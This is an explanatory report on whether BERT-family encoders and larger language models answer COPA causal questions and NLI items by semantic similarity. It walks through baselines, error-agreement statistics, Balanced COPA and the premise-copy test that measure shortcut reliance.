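# Do language models answer causal and inferential questions by semantic similarity? The tests and what they show

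## The task, the models and the suspected shortcut

The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) tests computer programs on everyday causal reasoning in English. One question reads, "The man broke his toe. What was the cause of this?" The program chooses between two answers, "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot." People easily pick the hammer. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, now pick it too, and the best answer nearly every COPA question correctly.

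A model could answer correctly by working out that a falling hammer can break a toe. It could also pick whichever sentence is closer in topic to the question, since a hammer landing on a foot has more to do with a broken toe than a torn sock does. Choosing by topic would be a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a particular dataset without using the ability the dataset's makers wanted to test. Researchers first looked for this shortcut in BERT and its successors, models from 2018 to 2020, and later in the much larger models behind chatbots.

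### The COPA questions

Each COPA question consists of a one-sentence premise, two one-sentence alternatives, and a question type, either "cause" or "effect". Half of the questions ask for a cause and half for an effect. Gordon's home page for the test, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives the toe question as an example and lists 1,000 questions, 500 for development and 500 for testing. The right answer is in random position, so guessing scores 50%.

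Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published the test in 2011. Until then, most work on common sense in AI had consisted of logicians writing out theories by hand, and there was no shared test for comparing newer methods that extracted knowledge from text. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) explains why the test asks for a choice between two sentences. A reader who hears that a man lost his balance on a ladder imagines many possible causes and effects, and a computer cannot automatically grade such open-ended answers, but it can grade a choice between two sentences.

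The topics came from personal stories on weblogs and from a Library of Congress list of subject terms for pictures, according to *UTDHLT* (Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, 2012), which describes a system that competed on the test. *An Encoder-decoder Approach to Predicting Causal Relations in Stories* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2018) reports that a single author wrote all the items and kept every sentence to one clause in the past tense. Other people then answered the items, and their agreement was very high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Two raters disagreed on 26 of the 1,000 items, and the makers replaced those.

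The wrong alternatives took the most care to write. Goodwin and colleagues quote the 2011 paper's aim of impeding "purely associative methods", meaning programs that rely only on which words tend to occur together. Roemmele and Gordon (2024), in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, explain that the author followed a rule: the wrong alternative should have some connection in meaning or time with the premise, but no salient causal one. The sock fits this rule because it is worn on a foot. Another item gives the premise "I knocked on my neighbor's door" and asks for the result. The right answer is that the neighbor invited the speaker in, and the wrong one is that the neighbor left the house. Luo, Sha and colleagues (2016), in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning between Short Texts*, point out that "door" and "house" often occur together, so a program that relies on word counts may well choose the wrong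 answer.

The wrong alternatives in COPA are also rarely absurd. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), which reuses COPA items, notes that both alternatives should be at least slightly plausible given the premise. A model therefore has to choose the more plausible of the two.

### How a fine-tuned encoder answers

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word, and each vector depends on the whole text. RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa are later models of the same family. Developers first pretrain these models on large amounts of text, mainly by having them fill in missing words. Researchers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a particular task. COPA came without training data, so researchers use its 500 development questions for fine-tuning.

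Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, and Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right*, use the same procedure. The program joins the premise to one alternative, always putting the supposed cause first. For the toe question, which asks for a cause, the input is "He dropped a hammer on his foot" followed by "The man broke his toe". Had the question asked for an effect, the premise would have come first. The encoder processes the pair, and the program keeps only the first vector of the last layer, h, which belongs to a marker at the start of the input. It turns that vector into a single number:

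z = w · h + b

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, both learned during fine-tuning. The program then computes z for the sock sentence in the same way and picks the alternative with the higher z.

Suppose the hammer scores 2.1 and the sock 0.4. During training, a softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The hammer gets e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^0.4), or about 0.85, and the sock gets 0.15. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, here about 0.17, and training adjusts the encoder, w and b together to reduce it.

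The encoder scores each alternative separately, so each score measures how well one sentence goes with the premise. The words "cause" and "effect" do not appear in the input. Only the order of the premise and the alternative shows which question is being asked, so a model whose scores hardly changed with the order would give the same answer to either question.

### Semantic similarity

Semantic similarity is closeness in topic and meaning. To measure it, researchers have a model turn each text into one vector, its embedding, and compute the cosine of the angle between two of them:

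cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this invented example, the broken toe is (4, 3), the dropped hammer is (3, 4) and the torn sock is (0, 5). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 for the toe and the hammer, and 15 / 25 = 0.60 for the toe and the sock. A program that picks the higher cosine gets the question right, even though the calculation involves nothing about weight, falling or bones.

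This works more often than chance because an event usually involves the same people, objects and place as its causes and effects. Han and Wang suspected that a model may have learned to recognise this shared context and little else. COPA's author could make the wrong alternatives related to the premise, but it is hard to write a sentence that is exactly as closely related to a broken toe as the hammer is and yet has no causal link to it. Some difference in closeness tends to remain, and Han and Wang found that a program using similarity alone answered 66.8% of the questions correctly.

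Cosine similarity is also symmetric, unlike causal relations, since cos(u, v) equals cos(v, u). Dropping the hammer caused the broken toe, not the reverse, but the similarity between the two sentences is the same in both directions. If a third sentence said that the man limped to a doctor, it would also be close to the premise about the broken toe, and similarity could not be used to determine whether the hammer sentence or the doctor sentence answers "What was the cause?" and which answers "What happened as a result?"

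### Natural language inference and a working definition of reasoning

The same worry applies to tests of logical inference. In natural language inference (NLI), a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "A woman is playing a violin on a stage," the hypothesis "A woman is playing an instrument" follows, and "The stage is empty" contradicts it. "The woman is a professional musician" does neither, since she may or may not be one.

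COPA is looser than NLI because the task is to choose the likelier alternative, not to decide what must be true. Gordon et al. (2012) stress that a COPA premise entails neither alternative. A man who loses his balance on a ladder may or may not fall off, so in NLI "He fell off the ladder" would count as neither following from the premise nor contradicting it. In both tasks, however, a program might do well by comparing the two texts on the surface.

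To distinguish reasoning from such comparison, a test needs a definition of reasoning based on the model's answers. In this report, a model reasons about a question to the extent that its answer changes when causally or logically relevant facts change and stays the same when only irrelevant facts change. If the premise becomes "The man's toe was cold", the model should choose the torn sock. If instead the man becomes a woman or the toe breaks on a Tuesday, it should still choose the hammer.

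The definition concerns behavior and leaves open what goes on inside the model. It also allows degrees, since a model may respond to some relevant facts and miss others. Changing a relevant fact often changes the topic as well. A cold toe is closer in topic to socks than a broken toe is, so a model that matched topics would also switch to the correct answer. A switch is therefore informative only when the changed fact does not also shift similarity toward the new answer.

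### COPA scores, 2011 to 2024

The first systems were exactly the associative methods that COPA's makers wanted to defeat. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

In the basic version, the program pairs every word of the cause sentence with every word of the effect sentence, averages the PMI values and picks the alternative with the higher average. Gordon, Bejan and Sagae (2011) compared several methods in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories*, and this one did best when the text came from personal weblogs. Goodwin and colleagues used pairs of words instead of single words and kept only the highest value. For the premise "The girl wanted to wear earrings", the highest PMI was −10.9 for "She got her ears pierced" and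 −12.8 for "She got a tattoo", so the program chose the piercing. Adding three more kinds of evidence, including phrases that state a cause outright, raised the score from 61.8% to 63.4%, which was not a significant gain.

Luo and colleagues used causal phrases instead of plain co-occurrence. They searched about 1.6 billion web pages for 53 patterns such as "A leads to B", recorded which words appeared as causes and which as effects, and scored 70.2%. Roemmele and Gordon's 2018 neural networks did less well, and taking account of word order did not help them. A network that ignored word order scored up to 66.2% on the test questions, while one that used it reached 58.0% at best.

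The encoders then raised the scores quickly, though figures for the same model vary. BERT-large scored 76.5% in Kavumba and colleagues' experiments and 69.5% in Han and Wang's. The leaderboard in HyperAI's *Question Answering On Copa* shows that the 98.4% reported for DeBERTa in 2020 came from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several models. Han and Wang's DeBERTa-large, a single model, scored 91.6%.

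| System | Accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | Gordon |
| Word co-occurrence in Project Gutenberg books | 58.8 | Gordon and colleagues |
| Word co-occurrence in 10 million weblog stories | 65.4 | Gordon and colleagues |
| Causal phrases from the web | 70.2 | Luo and colleagues |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 76.5 | Kavumba and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 87.7 | Kavumba and colleagues |
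| DeBERTa, ensemble | 98.4 | HyperAI |
| PaLM 540B, fine-tuned | 100 | HyperAI |
| Llama 2 70B, four examples in the prompt | 97.6 | Roemmele and Gordon |
| People | 99 | Gordon and colleagues |

The Llama 2 result differs from the ones above it because Roemmele and Gordon prompted the model instead of fine-tuning it. They showed it four solved questions and then a new one, stated the question type in words, listed both alternatives, and had the model complete a sentence with the answer. Size alone did not determine the scores of the eleven models they tested this way. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, scored 57.6%, and Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, scored 90.2%. They concluded that COPA would soon be outdated. The 2026 study of probabilistic inference accordingly uses COPA's effect questions to ask how likely each alternative is by itself, instead of presenting a choice between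 the two.

### Why high scores leave the question open

In 2012, when the best systems scored about 65% on COPA, Gordon and colleagues doubted that large text collections could readily supply what the test requires, and thought that programs might need automated reasoning to approach human performance. Models trained on text have since matched human performance. Either these models have acquired something that functions as reasoning, or the test was easier to pass without reasoning than its makers believed.

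There is direct evidence that models can answer some COPA questions using unintended cues. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the premise, and it still scored 59.6% because some common words appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Models may also have memorized answers. Roemmele and Gordon note that the test questions are online and that the large models may have been trained on them. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about COPA's source texts, which date mainly from August and September 2008. This is a smaller problem, because a weblog story does not contain the finished question with its two alternatives.

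None of this explains a score of 98%, and neither does simple similarity, because a model at that level also gets right most of the questions that the 66.8% program gets wrong. But a model could have learned a much finer sense of which events belong together without learning which one causes the other. Ordinary COPA questions would seldom expose this, because usually only one of the alternatives is causally related to the premise. A program that recognised related events but ignored whether the question asked for a cause or an effect could in principle score close to 100%. Han and Wang therefore changed the questions. In one experiment they added a copy of the premise as a third answer, and in another they made the two alternatives a cause and an effect of the same event.

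## How far similarity alone gets, and what would show that a model relies on it

Han and Wang's fine-tuned BERT-large scored 69.5% on COPA, close to the 66.8% scored by the program that used similarity alone. They took the small difference as a sign that BERT depends too much on semantic similarity.

### Two scores that are close together

The similarity program comes from a free software package, *semantic-text-similarity* (Mulyar, 2020). It is a BERT model fine-tuned on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. It gives two sentences a score between 0 and 5, and its scores on held-out pairs correlate at 0.893 with the human ratings. It was not fine-tuned to judge cause and effect. Its scores are still not a pure measure of topic, because BERT may have learned during pretraining which events tend to go together, and that knowledge could influence the scores.

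*RAR-b* (2024) applies the same kind of baseline to other tests, including PIQA, on everyday physical tasks, and SIQA, on social situations. An encoder turns the question and each answer option into separate vectors, and the program picks the option closest to the question. The practical aim is to find out whether a search engine built on embeddings would rank a tempting wrong answer above the right one.

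One weakness of the comparison on COPA is that BERT's score depends on who trains it. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, BERT-large scored 76.5%, which is 9.7 points above the similarity program instead of 2.7. The paper also lists BERT-large scores of 70.5%, 75.0% and 75.4% from three other groups.

Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but their training procedures differ. Kavumba and colleagues tried six learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) and averaged three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Han and Wang averaged up to 20 runs, leaving out any in which the model scored below 80% on its training questions. That should raise the average, so it cannot explain their lower figure. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning a model with 340 million parameters is unstable with so few examples, about 450 in both studies.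 Both groups used the remaining 50 questions to choose settings or decide when to stop. One question more or less among those 50 changes the score by two points, so chance strongly affects which version of the model they kept.

### What two totals can and cannot show

Even if both of Han and Wang's figures were exact, we could learn little from them about how BERT chooses its answers. Suppose both are for the 500 test questions. The similarity program then gets 334 right and 166 wrong, and BERT gets an average of 347.5 right and 152.5 wrong. If BERT's mistakes fell on entirely different questions from the program's, the two would disagree on 166 + 152.5 = 318.5 questions and agree on only 36.3%. If BERT instead got right everything the program did, plus 13.5 more questions, they would agree on 97.3%.

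Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give these limits as general formulas. For two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong lies between

|p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

When a question has only two alternatives, two systems that are both wrong must have picked the same answer, so this share is also how often their answers agree. If the systems were unrelated, they would still agree by chance on

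p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the questions, which is 56.6% for BERT and the similarity program. Agreement therefore has to be well above 56.6% before it suggests that BERT and the program have anything in common.

Geirhos and colleagues developed the method to compare people with image-recognition networks. They correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that COPA's makers used to measure agreement between their raters:

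κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For BERT and the similarity program, κ could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.94. Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, imagine a system that copies another system's answers on some share of the questions and answers the rest independently. They prove that κ equals the copied share when the two systems are equally accurate, and BERT and the similarity program are close enough in accuracy for this to hold almost exactly. If κ were 0.5, BERT would be answering as though it copied the program on about half of the questions. The estimate is fairly rough for a test of COPA's size, because Klein and colleagues find that the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2 even with 400 questions.

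High agreement would not prove that the model relies on similarity either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, always produce the same output by different methods. Making the same errors is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but it is not sufficient. Language models also tend to fail on the same questions for reasons unrelated to any one shortcut. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The similarity program is itself a version of BERT, so some of its agreement with the model could come from their shared pretraining.

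### Splitting the questions by similarity

A better test is to check which questions BERT gets wrong. According to the similarity program, the right answer is the more similar alternative in 334 of the 500 questions, and the wrong answer is more similar in the other 166. A model that only matches topics would get all of the 334 right and all of the 166 wrong. A model that doesn't use similarity should do equally well on both groups, other things being equal. The table shows several combinations of scores on the two groups that would produce BERT's 69.5%, with a model that only matches topics for comparison.

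| Hypothetical model | Right answer more similar (334) | Wrong answer more similar (166) | All 500 | Gap | Agreement with the similarity program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure matcher | 100% | 0% | 66.8% | 100 | 100% |
| As close to a matcher as 69.5% allows | 100% | 8.1% | 69.5% | 91.9 | 97.3% |
| Partly relies on similarity | 80% | 48.4% | 69.5% | 31.6 | 70.6% |
| Ignores similarity | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0 | 56.6% |
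| Tends to avoid similar answers | 54.3% | 100% | 69.5% | −45.7 | 36.3% |

The total is the same in the last four rows, so only the gap between the two groups shows how much the model relies on similarity. Suppose the model, like Klein and colleagues' copier, copies the similarity program on a share c of the questions and is right with probability r on the others, whichever answer is more similar. Its accuracy is then c + (1 − c)r in the first group and (1 − c)r in the second, so the gap is exactly c. A model that scores 80% and 48.4% would be copying on 31.6% of the questions and answering the rest with an accuracy of about 71%.

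Han and Wang report only the totals, so we don't know where BERT falls in the table. With groups of this size, a measured gap of 31.6 points would have a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to distinguish moderate reliance from none.

But a gap could also arise because the 166 questions are harder. A right answer that has little in common with the premise may describe a less typical cause, which people might also find less obvious. A fair test would need some estimate of difficulty, such as how people or quite different kinds of systems score on the same two groups. Anyone running it would also need to state which measure of similarity they used, since a model could rely on finer kinds of relatedness than Mulyar's program measures.

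The test reveals less about the best models because they make so few mistakes. DeBERTa-large, at 91.6%, got 42 questions wrong. If all 42 were among the 166, its accuracy there would be 74.7% and the gap 25.3 points. For the DeBERTa ensemble, at 98.4%, the gap could be at most 4.8 points. The best encoders therefore cannot be choosing most of their COPA answers the way the similarity program does. These limits don't show what such models would do on questions where the wrong answer was much more similar to the premise than it usually is in COPA.

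### Cues in the answers alone

A program that matches topics needs both the premise and an alternative, because similarity is a relation between the two. A fine-tuned encoder can also learn a shortcut that does not involve the premise. Researchers look for such shortcuts with a partial-input baseline. They remove a part of the question that should be essential, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still beats guessing. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on COPA's alternatives alone, and it scored 59.6%.

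They traced this result to token cues, words in the alternatives that predict the right answer whatever the premise says. To find them, they counted the questions in which a word appears in one alternative but not in the other, and computed two figures for each word:

- Coverage is the share of all questions in which the word appears in only one of the alternatives.
- Productivity is the share of those questions in which that alternative is the right one.

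The word "a" appears in only one alternative in 106 of the 500 training questions, so its coverage is 21.2%. The alternative with "a" is right in 61 of those 106 questions, so the word's productivity is 57.5%. A word with no predictive value would have a productivity of 50%. A low productivity is as useful to a model as a high one. The productivity of "the" is 38.8%, so when only one alternative contains "the", the other is right 61.2% of the time.

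One such word does not help much. A program that chose the alternative containing "a" whenever only one did, and guessed otherwise, would score only 51.6% on the training questions. RoBERTa presumably reached 59.6% by combining many weak cues.

To test whether models also use these cues when they can see the premise, Kavumba and colleagues split the test questions into two groups. The 190 Easy questions were those the RoBERTa model without premises got right in all three training runs, and the 310 Hard questions were those it got wrong at least once. The logic is the same as in the split by similarity, but the shortcut is different. BERT scored 83.9% on the Easy questions and 71.9% on the Hard ones.

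The older word-counting systems provide the estimate of difficulty that such a comparison needs, because they were not trained on COPA questions and so could not have learned which words predict the right answers. Gordon and colleagues' weblog program scored almost the same on Easy and Hard questions (65.8% and 65.2%), but a 2017 system by Sasaki and colleagues scored 75.3% on the Easy questions and 69.0% on the Hard ones, a gap of 6.3 points, which is as large as RoBERTa's. Some of the Easy questions may be easy for reasons other than token cues, so RoBERTa's gap alone is weak evidence that it uses those cues, though BERT's gap is about twice as large.

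### Balanced COPA

Kavumba and colleagues then removed the token cues from the training questions. For each of the 500 questions, they had someone write a mirrored copy with the same two alternatives but a new premise that makes the other alternative right. For example, one original question asks for the cause of "The woman hummed to herself", and the answer is "She was in a good mood", not "She was nervous". In the mirrored copy, the premise is "The woman trembled", and the answer is "She was nervous". Every alternative is right once and wrong once in the combined set of 1,000 questions, so no property of an alternative by itself, such as its words, its length or how common an event it describes, can predict the answer.

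Five fluent English speakers wrote the new premises, with instructions to keep as much of the original wording as possible, share few words with the alternatives, and avoid a direct association between the premise and the right answer. Three crowd workers then answered samples of 100 questions, and their majority answer was right for 100% of the original questions and 97% of those from the new set. The workers agreed less often on the new set, and some of the mirrored questions are a little tricky. In one, the premise changes from "I received a package in the mail" to "I received someone's package in the mail", and the reader has to notice the word "someone's" to see why the speaker would take the package to the post office.

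The test questions stayed the same. *Balanced COPA* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2020) repeats the results for BERT and RoBERTa and adds ALBERT:

| Model | Training questions | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | COPA | 83.9 | 71.9 | 12.0 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.7 | 74.4 | 0.3 |
| BERT-large | Half of Balanced COPA | 76.8 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | COPA | 91.6 | 85.3 | 6.3 |
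| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 88.9 | 89.0 | −0.1 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | COPA | 93.9 | 91.1 | 2.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | Balanced COPA | 93.0 | 91.9 | 1.1 |

BERT's accuracy gap between Easy and Hard questions almost disappeared after training on Balanced COPA. Its accuracy fell by nine points on the Easy questions and rose by 2.5 on the Hard ones, as one would expect if it had been using token cues and could no longer rely on them. Balanced COPA has twice as many questions as the original, so the extra training could explain part of the improvement on the Hard questions. When BERT was trained on only 500 balanced questions, the gap was 4 points, a third of what it had been.

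Kavumba and colleagues found similar evidence when they calculated how sensitive BERT's score is to small changes in each input word. The word "woman", which appears mostly in wrong alternatives, accounted for an average of 8.0% of the total sensitivity after training on COPA and 4.8% after training on Balanced COPA. This difference appeared for only a few of the most predictive words, and RoBERTa showed no clear pattern.

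Balancing the words in the alternatives does not control for their similarity to the premise. Another original question has the premise "The stain came out of the shirt", with "I bleached the shirt" as the right answer and "I patched the shirt" as the wrong one. The mirrored premise is "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes the patching right. Because bleach is associated with stains and patches with holes, a program that matched topics could get both questions right, while one that relied on words in the alternatives would get one right and one wrong. The instruction to avoid direct associations evidently did not exclude pairs like these. A model can therefore lose its Easy–Hard gap and still match topics, and Han and Wang found that most of the encoders they trained on Balanced COPA favored similar answers even more strongly than before.

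### What partial-input baselines leave open

A partial-input baseline could therefore score exactly 50% on a test that similarity alone solves perfectly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make the general point with an artificial dataset. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in a set of natural language inference questions. If the premise contains A, then B in the hypothesis means the hypothesis follows, F means it contradicts the premise, and D means neither. If the premise contains C, the same three words have different meanings. A model that sees only one of the sentences learns nothing from its code word, but a model that sees both can get the answer from the code words without understanding either sentence. A partial-input baseline misses similarity for the same reason, because measuring similarity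 requires both texts.

Success on partial input shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that has the full question may not take it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training on such data to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. The person will cheat if the relevant information is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when it is there.

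One study tested whether RoBERTa-base relied on the hypothesis alone after training on data whose hypotheses contained strong cues to the answer. The researchers picked examples that a model could answer from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, then rewrote the premises so that a different answer became right. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise has the girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new one has an ox carrying her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa got between 76% and 90% of the edited examples right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from "neither" to "follows".

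RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but it is less clear that it reasoned about it, because the new premise is also closer in topic to the hypothesis. For example, a girl on an ox in the Sahara resembles a girl riding an ox in a desert. Counting words was not enough, since a simple model that used only words and short phrases from both sentences scored 16% on these examples. But Srikanth and Rudinger chose many of the examples because that model had answered the original version correctly, which made it likely to fail once the answer changed. They claim that using the whole input is necessary for inference, not that it is sufficient. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the work to more tasks and datasets, but concludes that models trained on full inputs may still rely on partial-input cues, depending on the task and the data.

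Even when a large language model succeeds on partial input, it may not be using a shortcut. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models the answer options from three general-knowledge tests without the questions, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly on ARC, a test of grade-school science where guessing among four options would score about 25%. Reasoning in writing before answering improved scores significantly in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models saw only the options, and in 25 of 36 when they also saw the questions.

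Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of these written explanations, from three models. Some relied on trivial cues. For example, one model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and it picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The engine happened to be the right answer to the missing question, which was about exothermic reactions. More often, the models ruled out factually false options or worked out what the missing question probably was. When a model guessed at the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. Written explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these passed three standard checks, including one for whether they mentioned cues that the researchers had planted.

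RoBERTa without premises had far less opportunity to do this. It had learned the COPA task from about 450 examples, and a pair of alternatives such as "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous" does not indicate which premise is missing. Token cues remain the better explanation of its 59.6% accuracy.

### Topic matching in BERT's pretraining

The way Google trained BERT gives a reason to expect topic matching from it in particular. Besides filling in missing words, BERT learned next-sentence prediction, which meant deciding whether the second of two passages had followed the first in the original text. In half of the pairs, the second passage came from a different document. Such a passage is usually about something else, so BERT could solve the task by checking whether the two passages shared a topic.

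Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *ALBERT* and test it. They designed a replacement called sentence-order prediction, which uses two consecutive passages from the same document. They swap the passages in half of the examples, and the model has to predict whether the order is right. The topic is the same in either order, so it doesn't help the model answer.

They trained three copies of a small ALBERT model, one with each task and one with neither, and tested all three on both tasks:

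| Extra training task | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction (%) | Accuracy on sentence order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 |
| Sentence-order prediction | 78.9 | 86.5 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction was very good at that task but did no better than guessing when it had to put two passages in order. Lan and colleagues conclude that it had learned only to detect a change of topic. The model trained on sentence order did fairly well on both tasks. It also did slightly better on other language tests, averaging 80.1, compared with 79.2 for the model trained on next-sentence prediction and 79.0 for a model trained on neither task.

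This matters for COPA, where only the order of the sentences separates a cause question from an effect question. Next-sentence prediction failed to teach order, and BERT makes that prediction from the same vector that researchers use to score COPA's alternatives. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a vector that already indicates whether two texts belong together, and must use about 450 questions to teach the model that their order matters.

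Kavumba and colleagues tested BERT on COPA without training it on the dataset, choosing whichever alternative BERT rated as the more plausible next sentence. BERT-base scored 66.4% and BERT-large 65.0%, both close to the similarity program's 66.8%. These scores fit the idea that all three respond to topic, but again, similar totals don't show whether they succeed on the same questions.

Dropping next-sentence prediction would not necessarily stop a model from matching topics. Lan and colleagues note that filling in missing words already teaches a model much of the same information about topics. RoBERTa was trained without next-sentence prediction and ALBERT with a replacement for it, and both do much better than BERT on COPA. But they also differ from BERT in other ways, including the amount of training text in RoBERTa's case, so we can't attribute their higher scores to this change.

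## Adding an answer option that copies the premise

Two totals could not show whether BERT chooses its answers by similarity, so Han and Wang added the premise itself as a third alternative to each of the 500 COPA test questions. The toe question would then offer three causes for "The man broke his toe": "He dropped a hammer on his foot", "He got a hole in his sock" and "The man broke his toe".

The copy of the premise is always a wrong answer, because no event causes itself. It is also the option closest in meaning to the premise, so a program that chose answers only by similarity in meaning would always pick it and score 0%. Han and Wang assumed that the copy would not mislead people. That seems a safe assumption, but they did not test people on these questions.

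Adding any third option can lower a model's accuracy, so Han and Wang also made a control version of the questions in which the third alternative was a wrong alternative picked at random from the test set. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions with two alternatives, then tested them with three and took the highest-scoring alternative as the model's answer.

| System | Two options (%) | Random sentence added (%) | Premise added (%) |
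|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 69.5 | 59.3 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 88.0 | 86.7 | 71.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 91.6 | 90.8 | 77.9 |
| Causal statistics | 70.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |

Guessing among three options would score 33.3%, so BERT did much worse than guessing when a copy of the premise was added. The other encoders lost far less accuracy, but for each of them, adding the copy lowered accuracy more than adding a random sentence did. Han and Wang conclude that all four encoders are biased toward semantic similarity, BERT most of all.

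The last row shows a rebuilt version of the 2017 system by Sasaki and colleagues, which estimates causes and effects from phrases that state a causal link outright. Neither addition changed its answers much, presumably because people seldom write that an event caused itself. It also answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly than DeBERTa, so a system can evidently avoid choosing the copied premise without being very good at causal questions.

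### What the drop means

The encoders score each alternative separately, so adding a third cannot change the scores of the other two. In the invented example used earlier, the hammer scored 2.1 and the sock 0.4, so the model's answer changes only if the new sentence scores more than 2.1.

An added wrong option can therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one, but never the reverse. Every question that a model loses is one on which it had preferred the right answer and now gives the added sentence a higher score. The share of its right answers that it loses is

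1 − (accuracy with the added option) / (accuracy with two options)

For BERT and the copy, this is 1 − 11.6 / 69.5, or about 83%. For DeBERTa it is only 15%.

| System | Right answers lost to the random sentence (%) | Right answers lost to the copy (%) | Questions on which it chose the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 14.7 | 83.3 | 57.9 to 88.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3.5 | 22.7 | 19.6 to 33.3 |
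| ALBERT-xxlarge | 1.5 | 18.3 | 16.1 to 28.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0.9 | 15.0 | 13.7 to 22.1 |

The last column gives a range because accuracy doesn't show whether a model chose the copy on questions it was already getting wrong. At the low end, the model chose the copy only on questions it had previously answered correctly, and at the high end, it also chose the copy on all the others.

These losses give a rough estimate of how much each model relies on similarity. Suppose again that a model copies the similarity program on a share c of the questions and ignores similarity on the rest. The similarity program would always pick the copied premise, so the model would lose the 66.8% of those questions that the program used to answer correctly, and its accuracy would fall by 0.668 × c. BERT's accuracy fell by 57.9 points, which gives c = 0.87, and DeBERTa's fell by 13.7 points, which gives c =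 0.21.

If this estimate is right, BERT should score only about 12% and DeBERTa about 78% on the 166 ordinary questions where the wrong answer is more similar to the premise. Anyone with the fine-tuned models could check this without adding any options.

The control suggests that the estimate for BERT is too simple. A sentence from an unrelated question is seldom closer in topic to the premise than the right answer, so a model that matched topics should almost never choose it over the right answer. BERT lost about one in seven of its right answers to these sentences, so something besides similarity must be raising the scores of some wrong answers.

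### Other reasons a model might choose the copy

No COPA training question includes a copy of the premise as an alternative. Fine-tuning adjusts only the difference between the scores of a question's two alternatives, so it does not determine how high a copy should score. A copy might score high simply because the input is unfamiliar, and we could then infer little from the score about how the model treats ordinary alternatives.

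If so, the result should vary from one training run to another. Two versions of BERT with the same accuracy on ordinary questions might switch to the copy on very different numbers of questions, because their training did not determine how they would treat a copied premise. Han and Wang's 20 runs of each model would be enough to show this variation, but they report only the averages.

The model might also be detecting the repetition itself. An encoder compares every word in its input with every other word, and two identical sentences produce an obvious pattern whatever their topic. A model that scored this pattern highly would fail the test even if it judged all other sentences by their causal relation to the premise.

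A model could also pass by detecting the copy. Writers rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately, so a model could learn during pretraining to give such repetition a low score, yet it might still choose between ordinary alternatives by topic. DeBERTa's loss of 15% could therefore understate its reliance on similarity, just as BERT's 83% could overstate it.

BERT's pretraining may explain part of the difference between the two. BERT was trained on next-sentence prediction, where it may have learned to give high scores to sentences that share a topic, and it may have carried this over to COPA. A sentence and its copy share a topic completely. This would be topic matching, but results with the copy would overstate how often it decides an ordinary question, because both alternatives are usually on topic.

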